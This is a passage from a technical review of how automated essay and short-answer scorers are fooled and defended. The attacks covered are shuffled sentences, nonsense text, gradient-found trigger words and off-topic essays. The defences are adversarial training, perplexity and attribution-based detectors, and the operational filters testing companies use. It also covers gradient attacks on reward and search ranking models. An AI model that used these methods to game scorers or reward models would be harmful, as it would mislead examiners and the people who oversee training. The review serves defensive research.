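| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the third column, the best essays get lower marks than essays that human raters gave 1 out of 3. A real scorer would do less badly, since it is somewhat sensitive to order and can't identify full-mark essays exactly. Farag and colleagues don't report which essays lost marks, so this explanation is a guess, but it would account for such a large drop in QWK. In the last column, all the marks are too low, but the essays are still ranked correctly, so a later step could rescale the marks.

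### A two-stage system with separate networks

Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, shuffle every essay, and they also keep the zeros away from the network that judges overall quality. Their first stage consists of three networks with the same structure, trained separately. BERT converts each sentence into a vector, an LSTM goes through the sentence vectors in order, and the output layer turns its final state h_m into a score between 0 and 1:

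score = sigmoid(w · h_m + b)

Taghipour and Ng's scorer averages the states, but Liu and colleagues found that the final state gave more accurate marks. The final state may also make sentence order easier to detect, because an average discards most of the information about order.

The three networks learn from different targets:

| Network | Input | Target for an honest essay | Target for a spoiled essay |
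|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The essay | Human mark | Not used |
| Coherence | The essay | Human mark | 0 if its sentences are shuffled |
| Relevance | The question, then the essay | Human mark | 0 if it answers another question |

The second stage combines the three scores with simple measurements of the essay: its length, vocabulary size, number of grammar errors and clauses, and the mean and variance of its word and sentence lengths. It makes the final prediction with XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the coherence score is below 0.1. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees suit this problem because they can represent a rule like "if coherence is very low, give almost no marks, however good the vocabulary". To learn such a rule, they must also train on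 spoiled essays marked zero. Liu and colleagues specify the zeros only for the first-stage networks, but presumably use them in the second stage too.

Each step of training the coherence network uses 16 honest essays and a new shuffle of each. The network needed 120 epochs, or passes through the training data, so it trained on about 120 shuffled versions of each essay, compared with four in the joint system. That many shuffles covers nearly all of the 23 wrong orders of a four-sentence answer. An essay of 23 sentences has more than 10²² possible orders, so the network can't succeed by memorising particular shuffles. The relevance network needed only three epochs.

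### How well the two-stage system resists spoiled essays

Liu and colleagues tested their system on the ASAP essays mixed with an equal number of spoiled ones, whose correct mark was zero. In the last column, half of the spoiled essays are shuffled and half answer the wrong question. The figures are QWK, averaged over the eight questions:

| System | With shuffled essays | With off-question essays | With both |
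|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic score alone | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Simple measurements alone | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.651 | 0.883 | 0.709 |

The defense clearly works on the kinds of damage it trained on, but these figures aren't comparable with QWK on honest essays. Suppose the marks, which Liu and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 10, have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and a scorer marks every honest essay perfectly but gives each shuffled copy the same mark as the original. Its average squared error is 0 on the honest essays and 6² + 2² = 40 on the copies, or 20 overall. The squared error expected by chance is 24, so QWK is 1 − 20/24, or about 0.17. An excellent scorer whose marks don't change with the damage would therefore do about as badly as the two undefended versions.

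At the other extreme, a system that gave every spoiled essay zero and marked honest essays with a QWK of 0.773 would get about 0.96 on the mixture, because the zeros are so far from the other marks. The 0.883 in the table is therefore not evidence of unusually accurate marking. If each spoiled essay either gets zero or keeps its original mark, the same assumptions imply that about a third of shuffled essays keep their marks, but only about 8% of off-question ones do. This is roughly in line with Liu and colleagues' plot of predicted marks, in which more than 82% of the spoiled essays score below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

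Off-question essays are easy to detect in ASAP because the questions differ in subject and genre, and answers to question 8 are on average more than four times as long as answers to question 4. A network might identify many off-question essays by their length or style without comparing them with the question. A student who adapted a memorised essay on a related topic would be harder to catch.

Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately their full system, with its defenses, marks ordinary essays. They report a QWK of 0.773 on the original ASAP essays, the best average at the time and the best result on five of the eight questions. But they removed the coherence and relevance scores from the second stage for this test, because ASAP contains no adversarial essays. A testing company couldn't remove them for honest writers, because it doesn't know in advance who is honest. The two scores might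 lower accuracy by penalising honest but poorly organised essays, or improve it, since both networks learn from human marks as well as from zeros.

### Why zero labels may ruin one design and suit another

In Farag and colleagues' zero-label experiment, the scorer branch uses one average of its LSTM states for two tasks. It must separate good essays from mediocre ones by their sentences, and it must give zero to a text that contains exactly the same sentences as an excellent essay. Errors on the second task change the weights that the branch uses for the first.

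In the two-stage system, such errors affect only the coherence network. Even if that network learned nothing useful, the trees could still use the intact semantic score and leave out the coherence score. Shuffling every essay also keeps the network from learning that good sentences often receive a zero.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated it. The two undefended versions in Liu and colleagues' test apparently trained without spoiled essays, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data. Training the semantic network alone on the same mixture, with the same zeros, would help. If the network still marked honest essays accurately, the collapse would be more likely to come from how Farag and colleagues selected their essays than from the use of a single network.

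### Which essays to spoil and how far to lower the mark

*Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training* (2023) describes Prompt Swap, which pairs an essay with the wrong question, and applies it only to essays with above-average marks. There is good reason for this restriction, because a weak essay would get a low mark anyway and so would teach the scorer little about relevance. But the restriction carries the same risk as shuffling only the best essays. A scorer that doesn't yet take the question into account will learn to associate good writing with low marks. Adding fewer perturbed essays reduces this risk, as does an architecture that makes the damage easy to detect.

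Zero is also too harsh for minor damage. An essay with two sentences swapped is usually still readable, and a human rater might not even notice. *DREsS* (2024), which introduces a collection of essays by learners of English, uses graded marks instead. Its method starts with a well-written essay and spoils more of its sentences to produce a lower mark. Each trait has its own kind of damage:

| Trait | Damage |
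|---|---|
| Content | Replace sentences with ones from essays on other questions |
| Organization | Swap two random sentences, and repeat |
| Language | Replace sentences with ungrammatical ones, from a stock of 605 |

The method is meant to make up for a shortage of marked essays, but a defense could use the same labels. They would teach a scorer that shuffling harms organization, whereas a single overall mark of zero might imply that it also harms grammar. The method assumes that quality falls steadily with the number of spoiled sentences. That seems doubtful for organization, since moving the conclusion to the beginning could do more harm than several swaps within a list of examples.

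Kabra and colleagues asked people to mark several kinds of altered essay and used the average drop in marks as the deduction. The drop was two points for essays with altered grammar, so each of these went into the training data with its original mark minus two. They altered essays in five ways and trained on equal numbers of original and altered essays. Adversarial training improved all four of their measures of robustness, but only marginally. Perhaps the scorers were unable to learn more, or perhaps a two-point deduction provides a much weaker training signal than a zero. Testing both labels on the same essays would show which explanation is right.

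Mim and colleagues don't have to choose a mark for damaged essays, because their network learns from them before it trains on any marks. Since organization can also be moderately bad, they include milder damage. For example, they pick two sentences at random and shuffle only the part of the essay between them.

### Adversarial training on short answers

The most detailed tests of adversarial training come from content scoring, a related task in which a program marks short answers for correctness and largely ignores the quality of the writing. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) ran these tests on ten science and English questions from another Kaggle competition, with marks from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3.

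They produced 1,000 adversarial answers with each of 25 methods. The crudest method strings together random letters, as in the paper's title. Others draw words or word sequences from real student answers, list nouns related to the question, shuffle the words of a correct answer, or have the language model GPT-2 continue a student's answer from its opening words. The main measure is the adversarial rejection rate, the share of these answers that receive a zero.

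Ding and colleagues tested a feature-based system and a neural one. In the feature-based system, a standard classifier chooses the mark from the answer's length, its sequences of two to five characters and its sequences of one to five words. The neural system uses a recurrent network. Without any defense, the feature-based system rejected about 77% of the adversarial answers on average, and the neural system only 53%. The neural system was more accurate on real answers, however, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67.

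Ding and colleagues then added 1,000 adversarial answers of one kind at a time to the training data and tested the system on all kinds. Training on answers with shuffled words was the most useful. It improved the average rejection rate across all the attacks and, of the main countermeasures applied to the scoring system itself, did the least harm to the marking of real answers. They call adversarial training the most promising countermeasure they tried, ahead of changing the features or filtering out suspicious answers beforehand. But it slightly lowered accuracy on real answers and left the system still vulnerable.

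Shuffled words probably help so much because the classifier can't learn to reject them just by checking for real words, as it can with random letters. A shuffled answer has the same words as a correct one and differs only in their order. Once the classifier relies more on word order, stray words and fragments of words have less influence. This works only if the system has features for word order, as this one does.

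Ding and colleagues show these results only for the feature-based system and leave further work on countermeasures for neural systems for later. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that adversarial training can help a scorer, but weak evidence that it helps a neural one.

### Whether adversarial training is ineffective

Singla and colleagues dismiss adversarial training in one sentence when they introduce their own detectors. They write that such techniques "have been shown to be ineffective" against adversarial essays, but neither of the two papers they cite supports the claim.

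Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that the countermeasures they examined, including adversarial training, improve robustness "considerably" without completely solving the problem. This finding supports criticizing the countermeasures as incomplete, but not as ineffective.

The other is by Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*. They tested language models on general tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and found that 75% to 90% of correct answers on five of these tasks stayed the same after they shuffled the words of a sentence. They didn't test essay scorers, but Singla and colleagues say that the paper shows essay scorers to be insecure, and that Pham and colleagues tried adversarial training without significant improvement. The paper mentions essay scoring in its list of related work, citing an earlier paper by members of Singla's team.

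Pham and colleagues did try a remedy, but it isn't adversarial training in the sense of adding spoiled examples with low marks. They first trained a model to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then replaced its output layer and trained it on the actual task. This is closer to what Mim and colleagues did with essays. To measure the effect, they calculated

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

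where p is the model's percentage accuracy after they shuffle the words of sentences that it originally got right. A score of 0 means that shuffling never matters, and a score of 1 means that it reduces the model to guessing.

| Task | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text imply another? | 0.38 | 0.72 | +1.01 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
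| Is a film review positive? | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Are two online questions duplicates? | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 0.18 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

Training on perturbed essays with low marks raised sensitivity to word order by between about 50% and 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. "No significant improvements" could be a fair description of the last column, where most changes are tiny, but sensitivity to word order is the relevant measure for a defense against shuffling.

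Singla and colleagues would have had a better argument if they had cited the marginal gains that Kabra and colleagues found, or Farag and colleagues' drop to 0.449, both of which came from experiments on actual essays. Neither of the papers they cite tested Singla and colleagues' trigger words. Adversarial training might be less effective against such words, because an attacker can search for new ones after the developers have retrained the scorer.

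More recent work on short answers supports adversarial training for neural systems too. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) studies a transformer that marks answers in medical education. Three artificial gaming strategies all fooled the undefended system. Defenses including adversarial training significantly reduced the rate at which it accepted gamed answers (the false positive rate), whether the training and test answers used the same strategy or different ones. According to the paper, the attacks only approximate what students might do, and simulating more human ones is planned as future work.

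In most of these experiments, adversarial training protects scorers against the attacks used in training, though often only partly. The main exception is Farag and colleagues' network, whose performance on shuffled essays is unknown.

### Altered essays that keep their marks

Some researchers use the term "adversarial training" for nearly the opposite method. Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, change the wording of an essay and train the scorer to give it the same mark as the original.

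Their program first picks out the most important sentences. In each one it finds the most distinctive keyword, hides that word and a few words on either side, and has a language model called BART fill the gap with a new phrase. A filter then checks whether the new phrase still fits the essay's mark. It uses language models adapted to essays with each mark, and compares how likely they find the phrase q in the sentence s:

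R = L(s, q, y) / max L(s, q, y′), over all marks y′ other than y

Here y is the essay's real mark and L is the likelihood of the phrase under the model for a given mark. The program keeps the phrase only if R exceeds a threshold, so that the phrase is typical of essays with that mark and less typical of all others.

Philip and Tashu tested this on ASAP questions 2 to 5. These are the QWK figures for two of their scorers when the program replaced 30% of the words in the selected sentences and added half as many altered essays as there were originals:

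| Question | BERT, original data | BERT, attacked | BERT, retrained | LSTM, original data | LSTM, attacked | LSTM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.346 | 0.610 | 0.695 | 0.590 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.707 | 0.827 | 0.756 | 0.607 | 0.769 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.856 | 0.783 | 0.907 | 0.813 | 0.701 | 0.849 |

The retrained scorers mostly do better than the originals did before the attack, and Philip and Tashu conclude that their method improves performance with or without adversarial essays. The claim about performance without adversarial essays is doubtful, because they tested the retrained scorers on data that included altered essays and the originals on honest essays alone. They also made more altered essays for the rarer marks, which changes the distribution of marks and therefore QWK. The table shows that retraining helps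 a scorer handle this kind of rewording, but it doesn't show whether the scorer marks honest essays any better.

This method is useful against oversensitivity, since a scorer shouldn't change its mark when a student makes the same point in different words. It can't be expected to help with overstability, and training a scorer to keep its marks steady under more kinds of change could make it worse at detecting damage to an essay. The method also depends on the filter, because if some of the new phrases make an essay less sensible, the scorer learns not to lower its mark for them.

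Sharma and colleagues offer a different kind of alternative, a capsule network whose robustness they attribute to the features it represents, including semantics, coherence, structure, and grammar and spelling errors. It performed significantly better than earlier scorers on six of the eight ASAP questions. If its robustness holds up, a better architecture may be able to partly replace training on perturbed essays.

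### Relative targets instead of fixed marks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid fixed marks in another way. They work on programs that score texts for other purposes, including search engines and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. For most of their attacks, they require only that a spoiled text should not score higher than its clean version. If s(x) is the score of the clean text and s(x′) that of the spoiled one, they add a penalty to the usual training objective:

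penalty = w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The weight w controls how much the penalty counts. The penalty is zero whenever the spoiled text scores the same as the original or lower, so no artificial zero scores pull down the other predictions.

Their strongest method combines this penalty with other forms of adversarial training. On reward models, they tested it against an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words, much as Singla and colleagues did to find triggers. The attack has up to 512 steps to make a worse answer outscore a better one. Its success rate fell from 95.3% to 64.7%, and the average number of steps rose from 94 to 272. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. In models that rank search results, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time before the training and 0.3% afterwards,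 while ranking quality improved slightly. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made a model perfectly robust to any attack.

An essay scorer would need a stricter version for shuffled sentences. A scorer that gives a shuffled essay exactly the same mark as the original already satisfies their condition, even though it has failed to notice the damage. Developers could require a minimum gap g between the two:

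penalty = w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x) + g)²

The deductions that Kabra and colleagues collected from human raters would be a natural choice for g. Poor essays would need a smaller gap, because their marks have less room to fall. The scorer would still have to detect sentence order, so this training might not help a network that averages away most of that information.

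## The case for a separate detector of adversarial essays

Joint training and adversarial training both change the scorer, so they can also change the marks of honest writers. A detector leaves the scorer as it is. Singla and colleagues define it as a second predictor that outputs 1 if someone has tampered with an essay and 0 if not. The scorer marks the essays labelled 0, and a person reads those labelled 1.

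### Leaving the scorer alone

A separate detector leaves the scorer unchanged, so an essay that passes gets the same mark it would have got without the detector, whereas the joint system marks every essay with a retrained network. The detector will also flag some honest essays by mistake. Their writers lose little except time if a person then marks the essays. But giving them an automatic zero lowers accuracy on honest essays, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

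The second argument is that with a detector, people need to read only the few essays that look suspicious. Singla and colleagues present this as a middle ground between having a person check every mark and having nobody check any, the two options testing companies have mostly chosen. Texas already does something similar by sending answers to human raters when its scoring engine has low confidence, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). Ding and colleagues argue that adversarial answers should be rare because students who cheat run a serious risk, so a teacher can check the suspicious ones as long as there aren't too many false alarms.

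A detector is also easier to replace than a scorer. When developers retrain a scorer on a new kind of perturbed essay, its marks can shift, so they have to check again that a 4 still means what it meant last year. They can replace a detector, or add another for each new trick, without repeating that check.

The disadvantage of a detector is that it does not improve the scorer, so any adversarial essay the detector misses gets the same undeserved mark as before.

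### Abnormal attributions

Singla and colleagues' oversensitivity detector looks for trigger words, short additions that greatly change an essay's mark. It relies on integrated gradients, which they also used to divide each essay's mark among its words. A word's share is called its attribution.

Take an essay that can contain only the words "clear" and "very". Let x₁ be 1 if "clear" is present, let x₂ be 1 if "very" is present, and suppose that the scorer calculates

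F = 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₁x₂

An essay containing only "clear" gets a mark of 0.4, one containing only "very" gets 0, and "very clear" gets 0.6. Along the path from the empty essay to "very clear", the variables for both words equal a number α that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for "clear" is 0.4 + 0.2α, which averages 0.5, and the gradient for "very" is 0.2α, which averages 0.1. These averages are the attributions, and they add up to the mark of 0.6. The extra 0.2 for using the words together is split equally between them. In a real scorer each word is a vector, so its attribution is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in the vector.

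Attributions add up to the mark, so a trigger that raises the mark must also raise their total. Some of the increase could fall on other words, but much of it falls on the trigger. In a sample of 150 essays, trigger words had on average three times the attribution of words in normal essays.

The detector calculates the attribution of every word in the essay. A small LSTM takes only these numbers, in order, as input. An output layer converts the LSTM's last state into a probability that the essay contains a trigger. Singla and colleagues trained the detector on honest essays and on copies with various triggers added, then tested it on triggers absent from the training data. Half of the 600 test essays for each question contained a trigger. Average accuracy was 94.3% over the 24 combinations of three scorers and eight questions.

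For comparison, they trained an LSTM on BERT's representations of the words instead of the attributions. These are the results for the BERT scorer on three questions:

| Question | Accuracy with word representations | Accuracy with attributions | Precision with attributions | Recall with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| 8 | 60% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

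Precision is the share of flagged essays that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial essays that the detector flags. The attribution detector missed very few triggers. Most of its errors were false flags, and on question 2 it flagged nearly one in five honest essays.

Attributions probably work better because they look similar whatever the trigger is. A detector that uses word representations may learn to recognize the training triggers, which helps little when the test triggers use different words.

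Honest essays can also contain words with high attributions. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a gradient-based detector for other kinds of text. In an ordinary film review, the most influential words are often the adjectives that carry the reviewer's opinion. The detector checks whether hiding several of them changes the prediction, and because it does, the detector raises a false alarm. An honest essay might similarly resemble one with a trigger if it contains a few words that the scorer strongly associates with high marks.

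This detector is unlikely to recognize shuffled sentences, since shuffling hardly changes the attributions. It also depends on a particular scorer. Developers can replace the detector without changing the scorer, but retraining the scorer changes the attributions, so the detector may need retraining too.

### Surprising text

To detect essays that exploit overstability, Singla and colleagues use a detector that does not use the scorer and instead measures how predictable the text is. Research in psycholinguistics suggests that people spread information fairly evenly through speech and writing, so nonsense should disrupt this pattern.

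They first train the language model GPT-2 on the ordinary essays in their training data. Then they calculate each essay's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each word given all the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

The last step is to decide which perplexities are abnormal. For this they use an isolation forest, a collection of random trees. Each tree picks a random value between the lowest and highest perplexity in a sample of essays, splits the sample there, and continues splitting until every essay is alone. An essay with an unusual perplexity tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one has many close neighbours and takes longer. The forest converts the average number of splits d into a score:

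s = 2^(−d/c), with c = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

In this formula, n is the number of essays in a tree's sample, H(i) is approximately ln(i) + 0.5772, and c is roughly the number of splits that a typical essay needs. Essays with higher scores are more suspicious. With 256 essays, c is about 10.2, so an essay that takes 3 splits scores 0.82 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

The forest trains only on normal essays, so developers don't need examples of attacks. Its only input is perplexity, so it does little more than set an upper and a lower cut-off. The lower cut-off may help to catch essays that repeat a paragraph, because GPT-2 can easily predict text it has just processed.

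The table gives the share of each kind of essay that the detector classified correctly:

| Question | Normal | Shuffled | Synonym-swapped | BABEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 6 | about 99% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 83% | 100% |

Singla and colleagues set the forest to treat 1% of its training essays as abnormal, so it should flag about 1% of similar new essays too. This setting largely explains the figures for normal essays. Catching every BABEL essay with so few false flags is still a strong result, although BABEL's odd combinations of rare words are easy for a language model to detect.

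The synonym-swapped essays had about a fifth of their words replaced by words with similar vectors, which aren't always true synonyms. Singla and colleagues give the example of replacing "agility" with "cleverness" in "This exercise requires agility." The detector still missed 17% to 20% of these essays. Some of the misses may not matter, because the human raters wanted to lower the mark in only 78% of cases.

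Smaller changes would be harder to detect, since perplexity averages over the whole essay. Suppose a 400-word essay has a perplexity of 50, and someone replaces ten words with words that are a hundred times less likely. If the other words' probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises only to about 56.

### Shuffled sentences or shuffled words

The figures of 98% to 100% for shuffled essays are hard to interpret because Singla and colleagues shuffled both sentences and words in their experiments and don't specify which kind of essay they used to test the detector. They mention "sentence shuffle" when explaining the method, which suggests that they used essays with shuffled sentences.

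Shuffling sentences should have only a modest effect on perplexity. The words within each sentence keep their order, so mainly the first few words of each sentence become harder to predict. If sentences have twenty words and the first five become a third as likely, perplexity rises by about a third. Honest essays probably differ by more than that, since spelling mistakes alone make some much less predictable than others. A perplexity cut-off that flags only 1% of honest essays would then miss many shuffled ones.

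Shuffling an essay's words makes almost every word hard to predict. If each word becomes a tenth as likely, perplexity is ten times as high, and nearly any sensible cut-off will separate the shuffled essay from a normal one.

Until someone repeats the test with shuffled sentences only, the figures are weak evidence that perplexity can detect a bad order of ideas. The size of the effect makes it more likely that they refer to shuffled words, which are easy to detect, although the phrase in the explanation suggests sentences. If they do refer to sentences, this detector is far better than the joint system, which catches perhaps 60% of shuffled essays despite training on them.

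### Simpler filters for short answers

Ding and colleagues tested two simpler filters on short answers, aiming to reject as many adversarial answers as possible while letting real ones through.

One filter measures the share of non-words with the spell checker Hunspell, whose dictionary Ding and colleagues extended with words from corrected student answers. They set the threshold at 86%, which gave the best average of the two measures. The filter did well against adversarial answers overall, but it also rejected about 3.6% of real ones.

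These numbers are odd, because an answer with more than 86% of its words misspelled would be almost unreadable, and it seems unlikely that one student in 28 wrote one. The 86% may instead be the minimum share of real words. Either way, the filter can do little against the 14 of the 25 attack methods that produce text made of real words.

The other filter uses the perplexity of a unigram model, which estimates each word's probability from its frequency in the training answers and ignores the words around it:

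perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i))

The filter rejects any answer containing even one word that never occurs in the training answers, because that word has a probability of zero and makes the answer's perplexity infinite. It caught more adversarial answers than the non-word filter but also rejected more than half of the real ones. Ding and colleagues explain that a model trained on so few answers can't represent everything a student might legitimately write.

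The filter's problem with new words gets worse as answers get longer. If 2% of the words in real answers are new to the model, a 40-word answer has a 55% chance of containing at least one, and a 400-word essay has a chance of over 99.9%. The filter also can't detect shuffled answers, because unigram perplexity doesn't depend on word order.

The failure comes from this particular model and cut-off, so it isn't a good argument against perplexity in general. GPT-2 builds unfamiliar words from smaller pieces, so it gives them a low probability instead of zero, and its predictions depend on word order.

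### The pilot study

Singla and colleagues also tested their detectors with people who tried to fool a major testing company's own scorers. They recruited three experts with more than 15 years of experience in language testing and paid 20 college graduates from the population the company serves. The participants could consult the researchers' tests for overstability and oversensitivity.

Their strategies included writing BABEL-like nonsense, repeating words or sentences, inventing words, inserting triggers, switching to another language, using bad grammar, and copying parts of the question.

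The results are given as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Strategy | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, triggers, invented words and nonsense | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Bad grammar and partial copying of the question | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The averages imply a precision of about 0.86 for the strategies in the top row and 0.45 for those in the bottom row, so more than half of the essays flagged for bad grammar or copying were flagged wrongly.

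Better detectors may not solve this, because honest writers do the same things as writers who game the scorer. Bad grammar may be an attempt at gaming or a sign that the writer is still learning English. The detectors easily recognized bad grammar in complete nonsense but not in essays with only a few bad sentences. Many candidates also repeat part of the question to open or close an answer, which the marking scheme allows. Singla and colleagues conclude that developers should deal with this problem in the scorer. This is a significant concession, since a detector's main attraction is that nobody has to change the scorer.

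The pilot is better evidence than the tests on generated essays because people wrote the attacks, including some the detectors had not been designed for. But Singla and colleagues don't report how many essays the participants wrote or how many honest essays the pilot included, and precision depends heavily on the ratio between the two. Showing the participants the existing attacks may also have encouraged them to use ones the detectors could already recognize.

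The list of strategies omits memorised templates that coaches teach. A template made of ordinary sentences might not have abnormal attributions or high perplexity. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) found no earlier research on detecting such templates in tests of English proficiency. It also notes that students may write off-topic answers because they misunderstood the question or typed in the wrong box, which is another reason to have a person read flagged essays before anyone accuses the writer of cheating.

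### A second scorer as a detector

Another option is to compare the neural scorer with an older, feature-based one. Raina, Gales and Knill tried this in *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems* (2020), using transcripts from a business English speaking test. Adding the same six-word phrase to the end of every answer raised the neural scorer's average mark from 3.49 to 4.33 on a six-point scale, but raised a feature-based scorer's average only from 3.88 to 4.02.

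Their detector flags an answer if

F(x) − G(x) > β

where F is the neural mark, G is the feature-based mark after a linear conversion to the same scale, and β is a threshold. This is much like Farag and colleagues' flag, except that the second model is a complete scorer. It was also no worse at its normal job. Both scorers' marks had a correlation of 0.749 with human marks, and averaging the two raised this to 0.774. A testing company that still has its old scorer could therefore use it to improve ordinary marks and to detect attacks.

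Raina and colleagues compared this detector with three others, based on perplexity, disagreement among ten copies of the neural scorer, and relevance to the question. The detector based on the gap between the scorers worked best. The relevance check did worst, since a short phrase at the end of a sensible answer hardly changes its topic. They rated the detectors by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a wrongly flagged candidate may get a zero. The best detector reached 0.8.

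The method relies on the two scorers having different weaknesses. It should be less useful against BABEL essays, which can get high marks from feature-based scorers too.

### General detectors of adversarial text

Outside education, researchers have developed detectors for classifiers that sort texts into categories. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the theory that adversarial texts lie close to the boundary between two categories, where small changes have large effects. Their method ranks the words of a text by their influence on the prediction, usually with gradients. It then hides each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the classifier's internal representation moves:

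s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k)

Here e is the vector that represents the whole text, and e_k is the vector with word k hidden. s_k is zero when hiding the word leaves the vector's direction unchanged, because the cosine is then 1. A small recurrent network processes the influence and sensitivity values in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or not.

Sensitivity averaged 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for honest ones. Tuck and Verma report an accuracy of over 85%. Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, accuracy averages about 88% but ranges from 75.5% to 96.8%. The method requires access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of attacks. Detectors usually transferred well to attacks they weren't trained on, but F1 fell to 0.649 when a detector trained on altered letters was tested on word substitutions that fit their context.

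RTD-Guard works without access to the classifier's internals or examples of attacks. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognize words that another model had replaced. RTD-Guard hides the five words ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than about 0.3. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a detector rates a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing would give 50%. RTD-Guard scored 96.5% to 98.9%, and GPT-2 perplexity scored 63% to 89%. Perplexity did particularly badly when the attacker chose replacements that fit the context. This suggests that such replacements would also be harder to catch in essays than those of Singla and colleagues, who chose replacements only for their similarity to the original word.

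Both teams worked with reviews and news articles in which an attacker had changed a few words or letters without changing the correct answer, as in attacks on image classifiers. Trigger words are the closest equivalent in essay scoring, and the two methods might help against them if adapted to models that give marks instead of categories.

They are much less suitable for nonsense and shuffled essays. Both methods rely on predictions or representations changing sharply when a few words are removed, but an overstable scorer reacts too little. Such a scorer can give almost the same mark even when many of an essay's words are missing, so hiding five words of a BABEL essay might barely change its mark, and RTD-Guard would then let the essay through.

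## Detectors used in operational essay scoring

Testing companies mostly use older and simpler detectors than these. Many look for a single problem, such as an essay on the wrong topic. The detectors have to handle more than cheating, since a student may also paste in the wrong file, answer in another language or type nonsense out of boredom.

### Answers that a machine should not mark

Yoon, Cahill and colleagues (2018), in *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications*, describe how ETS handles such answers, which they call non-scorable. Some result from technical faults, such as text that the testing software failed to capture. Those that come from test takers mostly belong to seven types:

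| Type | Example | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| No response | A blank page | Minimum length |
| Wrong language | An answer in Spanish on an English test | Unusual sequences of parts of speech |
| Random typing | A page of keyboard mashing | Unusual sequences of parts of speech |
| Generic response | "I don't know" | Similarity to the question |
| Off-topic | A good essay on another subject | Similarity to the question or to other answers |
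| Repeated question | The question typed out again | Overlap with the question |
| Canned response | Text memorised from a website | Matches with known sources and other answers |

A scoring system can run detectors before it computes an essay's features, after it computes them, or after it predicts a mark. Running them after prediction suits scorers that estimate their own uncertainty, because the system can send the least certain cases to a human. If no human raters are available, as in practice tests and classroom software, the system either withholds the mark or gives one with a warning.

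Students may get a code or message instead of a mark, and it isn't always informative. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that ETS's practice service gave one BABEL essay a zero, with a single explanation covering off-topic, foreign-language, copied and illegible answers, and a note that the essay was too long to mark accurately. Vantage's *Nonscorable Essays (n/a)* (2025), a guide to the classroom program MY Access, is more specific. It lists four reasons (too short, off topic, repetitious and copied question) and explains how to revise the essay in each case.

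### One essay's route through e-rater

Yoon and colleagues describe what would happen to a memorised, off-topic essay on a high-stakes English test that uses e-rater. For example, a test taker asked whether people were friendlier in the past might memorise an essay in favour of public transport, add an opening sentence about people today, and submit 300 words of correct English.

A human rater reads the essay first. If the rater finds it off-topic or meaningless, a second human reads it and e-rater never marks it. Suppose the first rater is generous and gives it 3 out of 5.

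The essay then goes to e-rater, which labels each word's part of speech and looks for sequences that are unusual in English. The memorised essay passes this check, which is meant to catch gibberish and foreign languages. Next, e-rater computes the essay's features and compares it with the training essays in length, vocabulary and other respects. Few honest answers about friendliness discuss buses and roads, so e-rater may well flag the essay and send it to another human. It does the same if one of its components, such as the parser that analyses sentence structure, indicates that its output may be unreliable.

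If the essay passes all these filters, e-rater marks it, and a mark far from the human's also sends it to another reader. On the GRE, ETS introduced e-rater as a check on the human mark, with a threshold of half a point, according to *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*. With that threshold, an e-rater mark of 4 would send this essay to another human reader. Fooling e-rater alone therefore gains the test taker nothing and may draw attention to her essay.

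Yoon and colleagues report how often each filter flagged an essay in a sample of more than two million:

| Filter | Share of essays flagged | Average final mark (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
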